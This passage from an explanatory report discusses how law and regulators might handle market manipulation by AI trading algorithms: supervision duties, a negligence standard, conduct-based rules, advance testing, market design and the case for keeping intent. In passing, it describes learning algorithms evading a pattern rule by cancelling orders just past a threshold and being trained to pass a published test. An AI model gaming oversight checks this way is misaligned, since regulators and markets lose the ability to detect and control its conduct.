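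The United States also has a duty of this kind. CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise their business diligently, and *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price* (Scopino, 2016) examines claims for failure to do so. The CFTC can bring such a claim without showing that anyone meant to manipulate a price. But the regulation covers only those registered with the CFTC, so some firms that trade only their own money may fall outside it.

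Supervision duties do not guarantee that anyone pays for the harm. If a firm takes every reasonable step and its algorithm still manipulates the market, the firm may have done nothing wrong and may keep the profit unless another rule requires it to return the money.

### Proposals to change the law

In December 2023, Senator Mark Warner introduced the FAIRR Act, a bill that would have removed the need to prove scienter when someone deploys an AI system that breaks US securities law. A person who had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent the breach would have had a defence. Rauterberg, whose research with colleagues partly inspired the bill, says it would in effect have replaced intent with negligence. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

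A negligence standard is attractive because regulators could win more cases and so deter schemes with smaller penalties. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a £1 million penalty failed to deter a scheme that gains £60,000 each time. If easier proof raised the chance to 20%, a penalty of £400,000 would be enough, since the expected cost would be £80,000.

*The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr and co-authors, proposes defining manipulation by conduct, making brokers act as gatekeepers, testing algorithms in advance, and designing markets that are harder to manipulate.

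A rule based on conduct might prohibit a pattern of orders, such as repeatedly placing large bids, selling, and cancelling the bids within a second. A regulator could apply it without establishing anyone's intent. But an algorithm trained to avoid penalties could learn to cancel after 1.1 seconds, and the regulator would have to revise the pattern or define it more broadly. A broader definition would catch a larger number of honest traders.

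Brokers could block suspicious orders before they reach an exchange, but they see only part of a client's trading. If a client manipulates a benchmark and holds the contracts that profit from it at another firm, the broker sees only that the client overpaid for shares. Exchanges and regulators can combine more of the records, but usually after the trades have happened.

Advance testing would reveal some harmful strategies before they reach the market. It works best for an algorithm that stops learning before the test. If a firm retrains its algorithm every night, the strategy it uses in March is not the one that passed the test in January. Requiring a new test after each change would be expensive, and small firms would find the cost hardest to bear. Once a test is published, an algorithm can also be trained to pass it, in addition to making a profit.

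Market design can remove the incentive to manipulate a price without requiring any evidence about the algorithm. In the benchmark example, the trader owned contracts on 500,000 shares, but only 100,000 shares traded in the half-hour that set the benchmark. If the benchmark covered a longer period in which 600,000 shares traded, the same purchase would cost £5,000 and add only about £4,200 to the contracts' value. A profit-maximising algorithm would then have no reason to make the purchase, whatever its designer had intended. However, an average over several hours is less useful to someone who wants the price at a particular time.

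### The case for keeping intent

The requirement to prove intent protects honest traders as well as dishonest ones. When Coscia argued that the spoofing ban was too vague, Judge Ripple replied that prosecutors could charge only people who intended to cancel an order when they placed it. Without that limit, a market maker who withdraws a large bid after bad news could look much like a spoofer.

An effects-based rule could catch many honest traders. Suppose one in 1,000 sequences of orders is harmful, and a screening test identifies 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million sequences, it flags 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. That is acceptable if each flag leads to an inquiry, but not if it leads to an automatic fine. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) published an argument for judging a whole trading strategy, so that regulators can identify manipulative intent and separate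 the manipulative parts from the rest. Traders who supply liquidity or speculate often need the same kinds of orders as manipulators.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that removing the intent requirement is especially difficult in criminal law, because people expect prison to be a punishment for choosing to do wrong. It also reports that researchers are looking for ways to close the enforcement gap without discouraging useful AI in markets. One reasonable approach is to reserve prison for deliberate manipulation and use civil penalties and supervision rules for learned strategies that nobody intended. EU and UK law already come close to this.

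Some would say existing duties are therefore enough, which fits Hall's November 2026 speech. The argument is stronger in Europe, where testing duties apply specifically to algorithmic trading and manipulation law is based on effects. It is weaker in the United States, where the spoofing ban does not cover recklessness and supervision duties depend on a firm's registration. In both places, it depends on supervisors having the staff and skill to recognise an inadequate test.

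Regulators have recently mostly avoided the question of who is liable for a strategy that nobody designed. Choudhuri observes in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has concentrated on disclosure, including cases of "AI-washing", in which firms exaggerate their use of AI. ESMA's 2026 briefing concerns how authorities supervise firms under existing rules. In the UK, the Bank of England's statements in 2025 and 2026 have mainly addressed risks to the whole market.

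### Spurious strategies and the law

A firm that trades on the third letter of ticker symbols generally breaks no law. Its orders are genuine and needn't mislead anyone, and the firm itself is likely to bear the losses. Tests that satisfy a market regulator may not expose the mistake, since an algorithm can stay within its order limits and trade in an orderly way while steadily losing money.

The law becomes relevant if the firm sells the strategy to others and misleads them. A fund that claims to have tested one rule when it tested 6,006 has told its clients something false. But if it honestly believes in the rule and describes its tests accurately, clients who lose money may have no claim. Before investing, clients can ask how many rules the fund tried, how it counted them, and how the chosen rule has performed since it started trading real money.
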